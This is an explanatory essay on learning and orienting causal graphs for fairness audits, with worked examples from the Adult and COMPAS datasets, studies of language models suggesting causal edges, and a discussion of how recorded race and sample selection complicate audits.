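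An analyst can reverse some arrows without changing the independences the graph implies. In a fully directed graph, a reversal preserves the equivalence class only if the arrow's two ends have the same other parents. For example, when sex, occupation and income are all joined, an analyst can reverse occupation → income because sex is the only other parent of both.

An auditor should therefore record where each arrow came from. Someone who reverses an arrow that a colleague added from domain knowledge is disagreeing with the colleague, but someone who reverses an arrow that PC found is disagreeing with the data and needs to explain how PC went wrong.

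### An example: D-BIAS and the Adult data

*D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) presents an interactive tool that lets a user carry out these steps. The tool runs the PC algorithm and displays the graph, with undirected edges in orange. The user can add, delete, direct or reverse edges, and after each change a coloured bar shows whether the fit has improved. Once satisfied with the graph, the user looks for unfair paths and deletes or weakens edges on them, and the tool simulates a new dataset from the altered graph.

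Ghai and Mueller's main demonstration uses a random sample of 3,000 Adult records, about 6% of the dataset, to save time. With a sample this small, PC may have missed some weak edges. It returned seven undirected edges, which Ghai and Mueller directed by hand. Their arrows included education → income, education → hours per week and hours per week → income. These three variables are all joined, so if no other edge restricted the choice, Ghai and Mueller chose one of six possible acyclic graphs.

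The edge education → hours per week is easy to defend for most adults, but hours per week → income is less certain. Longer hours bring in more pay, but high hourly pay may also lead people to work more or fewer hours. The direction of this second edge matters for the audit because it determines whether working hours are a mediator between sex and income.

Ghai and Mueller then reversed two arrows that PC had directed, capital gain → education and marital status → gender, because they seemed counter-intuitive. The finished graph had four paths from gender to income. Two of them began with gender → marital status, so they existed only because of the second reversal.

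They judged three arrows out of gender to be undesirable and deleted them. In the simulated data, the gap between the shares of men and women earning more than $50,000 fell from 19 points to 6. The accuracy of a model that predicts income fell from 82% to 75%. These figures show the effect of editing this particular graph, but they don't show whether the graph is right.

Ghai and Mueller also ran a user study with eight graduate students and two software engineers. Most had studied computer science, and most had no background in fairness or data visualization. Each person used both D-BIAS and a simpler tool that removed bias automatically. To keep the comparison fair, the simpler tool showed the best final results D-BIAS could achieve. All ten participants completed their five tasks in D-BIAS, which included directing the undirected edges and identifying proxy variables. In a survey afterward,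 they rated D-BIAS higher than the simpler tool for trust, accountability and interpretability, but found it harder to use and more mentally demanding.

The study measured trust and usability, not the accuracy of the participants' graphs. The researchers could check participants' answers to the tasks, but nobody knows the true graph for Adult, so an answer could be correct only by the standards of the exercise. Ghai and Mueller cite earlier research in which people trusted a system more if they could adjust it, even if their adjustments made it imperfect. Higher trust is therefore poor evidence that users improved the graph.

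Ghai and Mueller could have tested participants' accuracy on an artificial hiring dataset they had also built, which had 4,000 applicants and a known causal graph. Participants saw it only in the tutorial. On that dataset, PC found many of the true edges and left others undirected, such as the one between age and work experience. It also drew a false edge between test scores and grades, probably because the data left out scholastic aptitude, which affects both. Asking participants to correct PC's graph and counting their errors would have shown how much their knowledge helped.

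### Whose knowledge counts?

Two of the ten participants worried that a biased user could misuse the tool. Ghai and Mueller share this concern. To demonstrate the danger, they strengthened the arrows from gender to marital status and from marital status to income, which reduced the share of women with high incomes in the simulated data from 12% to 1%. They recommend choosing users responsibly and keeping a log of their actions.

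A convenient choice of an arrow's direction is much harder to spot in a log than a doubling of its strength. In the case of the hiring system suspected of political bias, an employer who wants to report a small effect can argue that social and economic status shapes a candidate's politics, which makes status a confounder. A rejected candidate can argue that political activity has affected their status, which makes status a mediator. If the edge is undirected, both arguments are consistent with the data. The log should therefore include the reason for each arrow, in enough detail for an outsider to dispute it.

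Honest experts also disagree. Fang and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that checks whether any graph in the class satisfies a set of claims. If one expert states that X causes Y and another states that it does not, no graph satisfies both claims. The algorithm detects this conflict but can't determine which expert is right.

Putting each edge to a vote may seem a fair solution, but it can fail even if every expert is consistent. Suppose health, working hours and income are all joined, and three experts propose these orders:

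- health → hours → income
- hours → income → health
- income → health → hours

Each order is plausible. Two of the three experts put health before hours, two put hours before income, and two put income before health. Following the majority on each pair therefore creates a cycle, which no causal graph can contain. It is safer to build a separate MPDAG for each expert and calculate the effect under each. The dispute matters for the audit only if the results differ, in which case the auditor can report the range and name the edge responsible.

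### Language models as the expert

Experts are expensive, and a graph with 15 variables has 105 pairs, so several research groups have used large language models instead. They give a model the names and descriptions of the variables, and it answers based on what it learned about them in training.

Khadija Zanna and Akane Sano test this in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*. They built an artificial version of the Adult dataset with 15 variables, 28 arrows, noise and an unmeasured common cause. The arrows include direct ones from sex and race to income. They ask an early-2024 version of GPT-4 whether one variable causes another, and add an arrow if the answer is yes and the arrow would not create a cycle. Their method chooses the next pair based on the strength of the association in the data, the model's confidence and the number of earlier queries.

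The method drew 17 arrows, of which about 13 were among the 28 true ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of drawn arrows that are true with the share of true arrows drawn, was 0.585, where 1 is perfect. PC scored 0.382 and GES 0.473. Asking the model about every pair found about 23 of the true arrows but drew 69 in total, for a score of 0.470.

Zanna and Sano's method was also the only one to find both direct arrows, from sex and from race, without adding a false one from age. PC and GES missed both, and the two simpler ways of querying the model added age → income, which was not in the artificial graph.

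Two things weaken these results. Zanna and Sano tried many settings and reported the best from each run, which is possible only when the true graph is known. They also based the artificial graph on earlier fairness research, and the language model was probably trained on much of the same literature. Agreement may therefore show that the model reproduces the arrows researchers usually draw. The "false" arrow from age illustrates the problem. It was wrong for the artificial data but may be right for actual workplaces, since many employers do pay more for seniority.

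In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) examine whether a more accurate graph leads to a more accurate audit. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 arrows, in which sex affects the score on a cognitive test only through brain volume. They compared three ways of questioning the model and ran each five times. In the first, they asked about each pair of variables, and in the second, about the effects of each variable in turn. In the third, which is new, they asked for three complete graphs, merged the best two and had the model revise the result.

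For each finished graph, Nagesh and colleagues estimated the effect of sex on the test score from 100 simulated patients. With the true graph, the effect was clearly negative. They counted a run as correct if its graph also gave a clearly negative effect.

| What the model considers | Mean F1 | Mean number of wrong edges | Correct verdicts on sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair at a time | 0.586 | 17.8 | 1 of 5 |
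| One variable at a time | 0.653 | 13.0 | 2 of 5 |
| Complete graphs | 0.691 | 9.4 | 0 of 5 |

Overall, 12 of the 15 runs gave the wrong verdict, including all five from the method with the most accurate graphs. In four of those five, the graph had no arrow out of sex, so an auditor would have reported that sex had no effect. Asking about pairs instead produced a false direct arrow from sex to the test score in four of five graphs, and in one run the estimated effect had the wrong sign.

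Nagesh and colleagues traced the missing arrows to the revision step. The merged graph still had an arrow out of sex in four runs. The researchers then told the model to remove weakly justified edges, and in three of those runs it removed every arrow out of sex. One missing arrow among 19 hardly affects F1, but it can eliminate the only path that an audit is meant to detect. With a single path and five runs per method, the study can't establish how common this is, but it does show that an overall accuracy score is not enough to justify using a graph in an audit.

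Zanna and Sano warn that language models trained on web text may repeat social stereotypes as causal facts, a particular danger when the subject is discrimination. They also got lower scores for two existing methods than the original researchers had reported, and suggest that changes to GPT-4 may be part of the reason. An auditor who relies on a model should keep a record of the exact version, the prompts and the answers.

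Both studies used models that are far behind those of late 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence of how a current model would perform. They also set a harder task than an audit requires, since the models had to determine which edges exist as well as which way they point. Most of the errors about sex were missing or invented edges. An auditor could infer the skeleton from the data, ask a model only about the undirected edges, and use Meek's rules to check its answers for contradictions, although neither study tested this narrower task.

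## Why can nothing later in life cause a person's sex or race?

Experts can reasonably disagree about whether long hours raise income or high income shortens hours. They don't disagree about whether a job can change the sex a person was born with. The reason is a short argument about time, and it gives auditors their most useful piece of domain knowledge:

1. A cause comes before its effects.
2. A person's sex is fixed at birth.
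3. Marital status takes its value later in life.
4. So marital status can't affect sex, and no arrow may run from marital status to sex.

The same argument applies to race, and it rules out occupation, income and anything else that arises after birth as a cause. The argument depends on when a variable takes its value, not when somebody records it. An interviewer may note a woman's sex, marriage and salary within the same minute, but her sex was determined decades before the other two.

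The argument covers only immutable attributes. People can change their religion or nationality as adults, so it doesn't rule out arrows into those attributes, even where they are legally protected. The analyst also has to check that each of the other variables comes later. The Adult dataset includes country of birth, which is fixed at birth, as race is, so time order can't determine the direction of an edge between the two.

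Indirect effects are impossible for the same reason. If income affected sex through a chain of other variables, the last arrow in the chain would have to point at sex. If every other variable in the dataset arises after birth, there is no such arrow, and sex is a root, a variable with no incoming arrows.

Sex and marital status can be associated in a dataset for four reasons other than chance: sex may affect marital status, marital status may affect sex, something else may affect both, or both may influence who appears in the data. The argument about time rules out only the second, so it does not establish that sex affects marital status. An auditor who draws sex → marital status is also assuming that there is no common cause and no selection.

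When Ghai and Mueller ran PC on the COMPAS data, the algorithm drew an edge between age and race. Race is fixed at birth and a defendant's age at arrest is not, so race → age would pass the time-order rule, but race doesn't make anyone older. The white defendants were older on average than the Black defendants, which Ghai and Mueller attributed to how the sample was formed. They deleted the edge instead of directing it.

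### An arrow that points at sex

Ghai and Mueller relied on this argument when they reversed PC's arrow marital status → gender in the Adult data. (They gave the same reason for reversing capital gain → education, where it is weaker. Nobody is born with a degree, and a student can sell shares to pay for one.)

Rejecting the arrow from marital status was right. But reversing an arrow that PC directed doesn't correct the failed test or violated assumption that produced it, which may also have affected other parts of the graph.

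PC can mistakenly draw a collider when it misses a weak association. Suppose sex has a correlation of 0.4 with marriage and 0.1 with government work, and nothing else links marriage to government work. Their correlation is then only 0.04. With Ghai and Mueller's 3,000 records and 1% significance level, a standard test would miss this correlation about two times in three, and PC would then draw marriage → sex ← government work.

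An error elsewhere in the graph can also reverse an arrow at sex. Suppose sex affects marital status, which affects home ownership, but a faulty test has led PC to draw home ownership → marital status. PC then draws marital status → sex, because the opposite arrow would make marital status a collider. If the analyst reverses only the arrow at sex, the result is that collider, sex → marital status ← home ownership. This graph implies that sex has no effect on home ownership and that women and men are equally likely to own a home, although PC's tests detected a difference. The analyst should also have reversed the arrow between home ownership and marital status.

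A false collider would have required a second arrow into gender, and Ghai and Mueller mention none, so an error that spread from elsewhere more likely explains their graph. A violated assumption could also explain it. Later, they noticed that most of the men in their sample were married and most of the women were single, which they took as a sign of sampling bias. If they were right, the arrow gender → marital status may be no more causal than the one it replaced.

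An arrow into sex or race is therefore a useful warning. Before reversing it, an auditor can find the tests that produced it and repeat them on more data. Ghai and Mueller had about 45,000 more records available in the Adult dataset.

### Three tiers for every audit

An auditor has to name the sensitive attributes and the outcome before starting. Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt point out in *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both* (2024) that this already implies a partial order, in which they place the sensitive attributes in the first tier, the other predictors in the second and the target in the third.

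Suppose a dataset has two sensitive attributes, ten other predictors and one target, which makes 78 pairs of variables. The tiers rule out one direction for 32 of them: 20 pairs of a sensitive attribute and a predictor, ten of a predictor and the target, and two of a sensitive attribute and the target. They leave both directions open for the 45 pairs of predictors and for the one pair of sensitive attributes.

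Cohausz and colleagues justify the first tier by defining demographic variables as those that can't change within the setting under study, which is slightly different from arguing that they are fixed at birth. Schooling changes a pupil's attainment, for instance, but not their gender. They also count socio-economic status as demographic. That is reasonable for a child's family background in school records, but not for an adult's status in a study of income, because income partly determines status.

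The third tier depends on the dataset as well. A university decides on admission after it receives the full application. In COMPAS, new charges over the following two years come after the defendant's age and prior record. But Adult records income, occupation and working hours for roughly the same period, so placing income last is a modelling choice that time order doesn't fully support.

Algorithms differ in how they can use the tiers. Cohausz and colleagues tested three:

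- PC searches as usual, and the tiers direct only the edges that it leaves undirected. An arrow that PC has already drawn into a sensitive attribute stays there.
- Hill-climbing starts with an empty graph and keeps making whichever single change to the arrows improves a fit score most. With the tiers, it never considers a forbidden arrow.
- LiNGAM also leaves forbidden arrows out of its search.

Their test data came from eight known graphs with 5 to 37 variables, five of them standard benchmarks and three their own. For each graph, they drew 30 samples at each of three sizes, from 500 to 10,000 records, and ran every algorithm with and without the tiers. The figures below are edge counts divided by the number of true edges, so the figure for wrong edges could exceed 1.

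| Algorithm | Correct edges, no tiers | Correct edges, with tiers | Wrong edges, no tiers | Wrong edges, with tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Hill-climbing | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| LiNGAM | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

Hill-climbing did best. It always returns a fully directed graph, so where equivalent graphs differ in the direction of an edge, it has to pick one without evidence. An arrow that points the wrong way counts as both a missing true edge and a wrong edge, so correcting it improves both figures equally. The gain of 0.15 in correct edges and the fall of 0.19 in wrong ones suggest that the tiers mainly reversed arrows that pointed the wrong way. PC's two figures for correct edges aren't directly comparable, because Cohausz and colleagues also graded PC on which edges it should leave undirected, and the tiers change which edges those are.

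In their results by sample size, the share of correct edges at 500 records appears to fall from 0.54 to 0.49 when the tiers are added. But the breakdowns by size and by algorithm average the same runs, so their overall means should match, and with the tiers they are 0.61 by size and 0.66 by algorithm. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, so the apparent fall is not good evidence that the tiers reduce accuracy in small samples.

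The tiers improved the accuracy of the edges more than they helped with the auditor's question, which is how a sensitive variable relates to the target. Cohausz and colleagues also checked whether each learned graph showed this relationship correctly, and they describe the improvement from the tiers as not very large. With the tiers, hill-climbing identified a little over 75% of the sensitive variables that affect the target in a potentially problematic way.

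The domain knowledge in these tests was also guaranteed to be correct. Cohausz and colleagues chose the sensitive variables from those with no causes in each known graph and the target from those with no effects, so every arrow that the tiers ruled out was absent from the true graph. The experiment measures how much correct knowledge helps, but an auditor of real data also needs to know how often the tiers are wrong and how much damage that does. Choosing a few sensitive variables that had causes would have tested the damage.

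In a later journal article, *Causal graphs and fairness in machine learning*, Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2025) again report that such background knowledge makes learned graphs more accurate and benefits fairness assessments. They also call for including stakeholders, which makes sense for the many edges between predictors that the tiers do not settle.

### Which variables does the attribute affect?

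Knowing that the sensitive attribute is a root can make the rest of the graph unnecessary for some purposes. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, prove this for counterfactual fairness, a criterion for models that make predictions about people. A model meets the criterion if a person would have received the same prediction with a different value of the sensitive attribute. Let A be the attribute, X the person's other recorded features, and Ŷ(a) the prediction that the person would receive with attribute a. Then, for every y and every alternative value a′,

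P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

The comparison changes the sensitive attribute and lets its effects change too, but keeps the person's unmeasured background the same. If sex affects income, a woman's income might have been different had she been a man, so a lending model that uses income will usually fail the criterion. Matt Kusner and colleagues, who introduced the criterion, showed that a model always passes if it uses only features that sex does not affect. The task is therefore to find the variables that are not descendants of the sensitive attribute.

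In a partly directed graph, it may be impossible to tell which variables descend from the attribute. Zuo and colleagues call a variable a definite descendant if it descends from the attribute in every graph that remains possible, a definite non-descendant if it does so in none, and a possible descendant if it does so in some but not others. In the chain sex − education − occupation − income, with no edge directed, all three other variables are possible descendants of sex, so a cautious modeller would have to discard them all.

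If sex is a root, every other variable is either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant of sex, never just a possible descendant. Suppose there is a path from sex to another variable B on which no arrow points back towards sex. Removing any detours leaves a path on which variables two steps apart aren't joined. Because sex is a root, the first edge must be sex → V1. Sex isn't joined to the next variable, V2, so V2 → V1 would create a new v-structure at V1. Meek's first rule therefore gives V1 → V2. Repeating this step directs every edge up to B, so B is a definite descendant. If there is no such path, B is a definite non-descendant.

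Other edges may remain undirected. If sex, education, occupation and income are all joined to one another, putting sex first still leaves six possible graphs. The other three variables descend from sex in all six, so a modeller would choose the same features as someone who knew the true graph.

In simulations, Zuo and colleagues placed the sensitive attribute at random in graphs of 10 to 40 variables, so it was often not a root. Models that used only definite non-descendants were fair but left out some usable features. With 30 variables, their average prediction error was 1.02, compared with 0.85 for models built with knowledge of the true graph. Under the root assumption, this difference disappears because both kinds of model use the same features.

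Zuo and colleagues then applied the assumption to school records for 395 students, with sex as the sensitive attribute and the mathematics grade as the target. They learned the graph with GES. After they made sex a root, its only descendants were study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. A model without these features had an average error of 3.51, only slightly above the 3.49 of a model that used every feature. Its measured unfairness was zero, compared with 0.76 for the full model.

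That zero is not independent evidence of fairness, because Zuo and colleagues simulated each student's record under the other sex from a graph in the same learned class, so features that don't descend from sex in that graph couldn't change. Assuming that sex is a root fixes the direction of every edge at sex, but the algorithm still has to determine which edges exist. With 395 students, an ordinary test at the 5% level would miss a correlation of 0.1 about half the time. If GES missed a real effect of sex on some other feature, the model would use that feature and still appear perfectly fair.

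Zuo and colleagues expect the assumption to hold for most sensitive attributes. If something affects a sensitive attribute, as place of origin can affect religion, they follow Kusner and colleagues in counting it as sensitive too. *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020) similarly counts a mother's ethnicity as sensitive because it influences her child's. This works only if the dataset records the earlier factor. It also changes the question, because the audit now concerns the combined effect of the child's ethnicity and the mother's.

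### Why the total effect equals the raw gap

If the sensitive attribute is a root, its total effect on the outcome also equals the raw gap between groups. Confounding biases estimates through back-door paths, which Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, describes as paths that start with an arrow into the sensitive attribute. A root has no arrows into it, so there is no confounding to adjust for.

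If A is a root and C is a mediator, the share of people with a given combination of values is P(a) × P(c | a) × P(y | a, c). Setting A to a for everyone removes P(a). Looking only at people who already have A = a also removes it, because we divide by P(a). Both leave P(c | a) × P(y | a, c).

If C is a confounder instead, the share is P(c) × P(a | c) × P(y | a, c). Setting A removes P(a | c) and leaves C with its distribution in the whole population, P(c). Among only the people with A = a, C has the distribution P(c | a). The two results differ whenever C is related to A and affects the outcome.

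Without the assumption that sex is a root, an auditor may have to consider many sets of variables to adjust for. Suppose sex, education, occupation and income are all joined by undirected edges. The parents of sex could then be any of eight sets drawn from the other three variables. Four of these sets include income, in which case sex has no effect on income. The other four can each give a different total effect. If sex is a root, it has no parents, so there is only one total effect to estimate.

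The consequences for Adult are large. If sex is a root and shares no unmeasured cause with income, the total effect is the full raw gap of 17.4 points, not the half point that results from treating family relationship as a confounder. (Selection can still break this equality, and so can some of the rule's other exceptions.)

The equality can also be used to check learned graphs. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) applied PC, GES and FCI to the Adult dataset. The PC graph had a direct edge from sex to income and several indirect paths. The GES graph also had the direct edge, but no directed path from race to income. In the FCI graph, the only fully directed path to income from any of the four attributes examined started at marital status. Zanna and colleagues warn that a missing path does not prove that race has no effect on income.

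If race is a root and a graph has no directed path from race to income, the graph implies that the two are unrelated. But in Adult, about 25% of white people and 12% of Black people earn more than $50,000. Under the usual assumptions, there must be a directed path from race to income, so GES either missed an edge or failed to orient one correctly. An auditor can check this before examining the edges in between.

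What remains is how the total effect divides between paths. Suppose 60% of men and 30% of women work long hours, and the shares with high incomes are as follows:

| | Long hours | Short hours | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| Women | 40% | 10% | 19% |

The total effect is 19 points whichever way the edge between hours and income points. If hours affect income, the direct effect is the gap within each level of hours, weighted by the share of women at that level, which is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 10 points. The indirect effect is 40 × (0.6 − 0.3) + 10 × (0.4 − 0.7) = 9 points. If income affects hours, all 19 points are direct.

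Dividing the total effect into direct and indirect parts also requires a stronger assumption about unmeasured causes. Good health might lead people to work longer and also help them earn more per hour. If health is unrelated to sex, the total effect is still 19 points. But hours are a collider on the path sex → hours ← health → income, so comparing women and men who work the same hours opens that path. The 10-point estimate of the direct effect would then be biased, even if every arrow points the right way.

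## Where does the rule about sex and race fall short?

The argument from time concerns the sex or race a person was born with, but an auditor has only entries recorded later, and only for the people who ended up in the dataset. Later events can't affect the attribute itself, but they may affect the entry or determine who gets into the data. Circumstances from before birth may also influence both a person's race and the outcome. Any of these can make the raw gap differ from the total effect.

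### When the record changes

In 1979 the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth began following 12,686 Americans aged 14 to 22. At the end of nearly every interview until 1998, the interviewer classified the person as Black, white or "other". In *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States*, Saperstein and Penner (2012) found that 6% of these classifications differed from the previous one, and that 20% of people had at least one change.

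Interviewers' racial classifications tended to change with people's circumstances. Among people with the same previous classification, those who had ever been poor had about 30% lower odds of being classified as white the next time, and those who had ever been interviewed in jail or prison had 29% lower odds. The interviewers classified people just after hearing about their jobs, income and marriage. Saperstein and Penner conclude that racial differences are partly a result of inequality as well as a source of it.

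If they are right, a causal graph needs separate nodes for race at birth and recorded race. Poverty can't affect race at birth, but it may affect recorded race, which is what the dataset contains. An analyst who forbids the arrow from poverty to race may therefore be leaving out a real effect.

Kramer, DeFina and Hannon replied in 2016 that random recording errors could produce the same pattern. Gullickson's *Racial Fluidity, Social Status, and Measurement Error* shows how, using 10,000 simulated people whose race never changes. Unemployment is 10% in an advantaged group of 9,000 and 20% in a disadvantaged group of 1,000. At each of two interviews, a random 1% of people get the wrong label.

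About 100 people have a disadvantaged label at the first interview and an advantaged label at the second. About 90 of them are advantaged people whose first label was wrong, and about ten are disadvantaged people whose second label was wrong. About 11% of this group are unemployed, compared with 20% of the people labeled disadvantaged both times. Unemployment affected nobody's label, but this difference makes it look as though having a job moves people into the advantaged group. A regression that controls for the first label gives unemployed people about 1.5 times the odds of a disadvantaged label at the second interview. Comparing each person only with themselves at another time removes the bias.

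In *Still Searching for a True Race?*, Saperstein and Penner (2016) describe how their critics tested people's own answers about their race. The critics copied everyone's 2002 answer back to 1979, so that nobody's answer changed, and then switched 1.6% of the 1979 answers at random. Long-term unemployment appeared to multiply the odds of identifying as Black by 2.3, compared with 2.1 in the real data. Saperstein and Penner objected that errors would affect both years. When they divided the same number of errors between both years, the figure fell to 1.4.

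Their results for the interviewers' classifications are less reassuring. Simulated random errors reproduced the whole apparent effect of unemployment and poverty on the odds of a Black classification, and almost nine-tenths of the effect on the odds of a white one. The simulation treats every change in classification as an error, so these figures are upper limits on what error could explain. Saperstein and Penner reasonably conclude that error need not be the only explanation, but their figures leave little for social status to explain.

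Comparisons of the same person over time haven't settled whether incarceration changes how people are racially classified. Hannon and DeFina (2016), in *Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?*, examined the 620 people in the survey who had been interviewed in jail or prison. For 61 of them, the share of white classifications was lower in those years than before they were first incarcerated, and for another 61 it was higher. Saperstein and Penner replied that they find within-person effects in other datasets, and that their strongest causal evidence comes from research on how status cues affect the way people categorise others.

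Gullickson, who discloses a friendship with both Saperstein and Penner, also questions what counts as an error. Many Hispanic people in the survey moved between "white" and "other" because neither category suited them. Gullickson would call an entry an error only if it failed to record what the person answering meant at the time. If losing a job made an answer of "other" more likely, that would be a finding about race, and the graph would need an arrow from employment to recorded race.

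In an audit, it matters a great deal which groups are compared. About 84% of the changes in the interviewers' records were between "white" and "other". Changes between Black and white made up only 0.7% of all pairs of consecutive classifications. The Russell Sage Foundation quotes another group of critics, Alba and co-authors, who found "very little fluidity" among non-Hispanic white and Black people.

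People's own census answers show a similar pattern. In *America's Churning Races*, Liebler, Rastogi and colleagues (2014) linked the 2000 and 2010 answers of about 162 million Americans and found that 6% had changed their race or Hispanic origin. Changes were common among Native Americans, Pacific Islanders, people of more than one race, and Hispanic people answering the race question, but rare among non-Hispanic people who gave their race as only white, Black or Asian. When the Census Bureau re-interviewed a sample of households soon after the 2000 census, 8% of people gave a different race. The samples aren't strictly comparable, but much of the change over a decade may not be caused by life events.

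Mistakes in recording people's group can shrink or widen the raw gap. Suppose each group in the earlier table has 1,000 people, with success rates of 52% in group 1 and 28% in group 0. If clerks mislabel a random 10% of each group, the recorded gap shrinks from 24 points to about 19. If they instead list 10% of group 1's unsuccessful members (48 people) under group 0, the gap grows to about 28 points. Only the second mistake involves an arrow from success to recorded group, but both make the raw gap a poor measure of the total effect.

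Race in criminal records needs particular care because officials usually record it. Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024) interviewed staff who manage such records for *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* and found that race typically comes from the arresting officer's report, then passes to other agencies. When they linked justice records to Census Bureau data, which come mostly from people themselves or their families, the labels disagreed for 17% of defendants and 10% of prison inmates. Most of the disagreements concerned Hispanic, Asian, Pacific Islander and Native American people. Labels for Black and white people, the two groups Ghai and Mueller compared in COMPAS, were usually accurate.

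Finlay and colleagues also cite accusations that some police agencies have deliberately misreported race to hide racial profiling. If so, the profiling being audited would affect the sensitive attribute, race, as recorded in the data.

Recorded sex changes less often. In the youth survey, the interviewer's record of gender changed from one year to the next for only 0.27% of people. Random errors at that rate would shrink a 24-point gap by about a tenth of a point. A bigger problem is that a column may hold sex at birth, the sex on an identity document, or a person's current gender. The last two can change in adulthood, so the argument from time doesn't apply to them. The distinction makes little difference to an average gap between women and men, but it is crucial in an audit of how an employer treats transgender people.

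### Who gets into the data

In the COMPAS data, PC drew an undirected edge between gender and race as well as the arrow between age and race. Neither attribute in either pair causes the other, so either direction would be wrong for both edges. Ghai and Mueller attributed the gender–race edge to the data having more men than women, and more Black than white defendants of each gender, but unequal numbers alone can't create an association. To illustrate this, suppose two towns each have 10,000 people in each of the four combinations of sex and race, so that sex and race are unrelated in the population.

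| | Black men | Black women | White men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest rate in Northtown | 8% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Arrest rate in Southtown | 9% | 2% | 4% | 1.2% |

Northtown's police arrest 800 Black men, 200 Black women, 400 white men and 100 white women. More men than women and more Black people than white people are arrested, but sex and race are still unrelated among those arrested, because 80% of each race are men. Southtown's police arrest 900 Black men, 200 Black women, 400 white men and 120 white women, so men are 82% of the Black people arrested and 77% of the white people arrested. Sex and race are associated in Southtown's arrests because the ratio of men's to women's arrest rates differs by race. It is 4.5 to 1 among Black people and 3.3 to 1 among white people.

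COMPAS resembles Southtown, since about 82% of its Black defendants and 77% of its white defendants are men. A difference that large would almost never arise by chance among the 6,150 defendants in Ghai and Mueller's version. In a graph, arrest is a collider between sex and race, and it is constant in a dataset of defendants because all of them were arrested.

Arrest could create the association between age and race in the same way, if arrest rates fall faster with age in one group than in the other. But selection may not be the whole explanation. White Americans are older on average than Black Americans, partly because of differences in birth rates and life expectancy, so a sample of the whole population would also show some association. Ghai and Mueller write that these relationships "do not exist in the real world", which is true of causation between age and race but not of the association.

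Deleting the two edges was better than directing them, because an arrow in D-BIAS can only mean causation and the tool offered no other way to avoid a false causal claim. But a graph with no connection between age and race implies that the two are unrelated in the data, although PC had found a relationship between them.

The deletion can also mislead an auditor about the source of a gap. If white defendants are older and older people reoffend less, part of the racial gap in reoffending comes from age, but no path in the edited graph accounts for it. "Debiasing" the data doesn't remove this part unless age is downstream of an arrow that the user changes. D-BIAS regenerates only the variables at or downstream of those arrows and copies the rest from the original data, so the age difference otherwise stays.

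An analyst can instead draw a two-headed arrow, age ↔ race, which means that the two share a hidden common cause and neither needs to affect the other. This suits the part of the association that comes from population history. For the part that comes from selection, the analyst can add a node for arrest, draw arrows to it from age and race, and put a box around it to show that everyone in the data has been arrested. In both drawings, a non-causal path runs from race through age to reoffending. The analyst can close this path by comparing defendants of the same age.

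The box is also a warning about variables that the dataset lacks. Suppose 10% of Black people and 10% of white people are at high risk of reoffending. Of these, 60% will reoffend, compared with 20% of everyone else, so the overall rate is 24% for both races. Police arrest half of the high-risk people of each race, but they arrest 15% of low-risk Black people and only 5% of low-risk white people. For every 1,000 people of each race, this gives:

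| | High-risk people arrested | Low-risk people arrested | Share of arrested people who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 | 135 | 31% |
| White | 50 | 45 | 41% |

In this example, race has no effect on reoffending, but the data show a ten-point gap. Heavier policing makes Black defendants look safer because it adds more low-risk people to the group. Comparing defendants of the same age wouldn't remove this bias unless age happened to capture risk. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants have the higher recorded rate of reoffending, perhaps partly because heavier policing also leads to more new charges. The defendants' records alone aren't enough to determine how large these opposing biases are.

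The Adult dataset also shows signs of selection. Ghai and Mueller suspect that sampling bias links sex and marital status in it. The training portion strongly supports this suspicion, with 13,193 husbands and only 1,568 wives. Every American husband in 1994 had a wife, and more than half of married women were in the labour force, so differences in paid work can't explain a ratio of more than eight to one. Much of the association between sex and marital status in Adult must come from how its compilers selected or coded the records. An auditor who draws sex → marital status → income would mistake some of that association for an effect of sex.

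### Causes from before birth

The argument from time rules out causes that come after birth, but a child's race depends on the parents' ancestry, which comes before it. Ancestry may also have affected the family's wealth and where it lives, because of how other people treated earlier generations. If so, race is not a root, and there is a back-door path, race ← ancestry → parental wealth → education → income. The raw income gap then includes any difference this path creates.

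Suppose 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have wealthy parents, and the shares with high incomes are:

| | Wealthy parents | Other parents | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| Group 0 | 40% | 10% | 16% |

The raw gap is 22 points, but among people whose parents had similar wealth it is 10. If the auditor wants the effect of changing a child's race while keeping the family's wealth the same, the total effect is 10 points and the other 12 are spurious. If the auditor defines "race" to include the family's history, parental wealth is one of the ways race affects income, and the total effect is 22 points.

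Although the 12 points are "spurious" in the technical sense, discrimination against the parents may have produced them. There is good reason to separate them from the employer's own conduct when auditing one employer, and to include them when studying racial inequality in a whole society.

The Standard Fairness Model, a template proposed by Plečko and Bareinboim, allows for such common sources. Its graph contains the sensitive attribute X, the confounders C, the mediators M and the outcome Y. One-headed arrows run from X to M and Y, from C to M and Y, and from M to Y. A two-headed arrow joins X and C. *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, by Maasch, Gan and colleagues, uses the same template and explains that two-headed arrows mark possible hidden confounding.

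With a two-headed arrow, the auditor doesn't have to choose between X → C and C → X when both are implausible. In COMPAS, for example, X could be race and C could be age and gender. The edges that puzzled Ghai and Mueller would then become race ↔ age and race ↔ gender, and the auditor would treat any difference in reoffending that arose through them as spurious.

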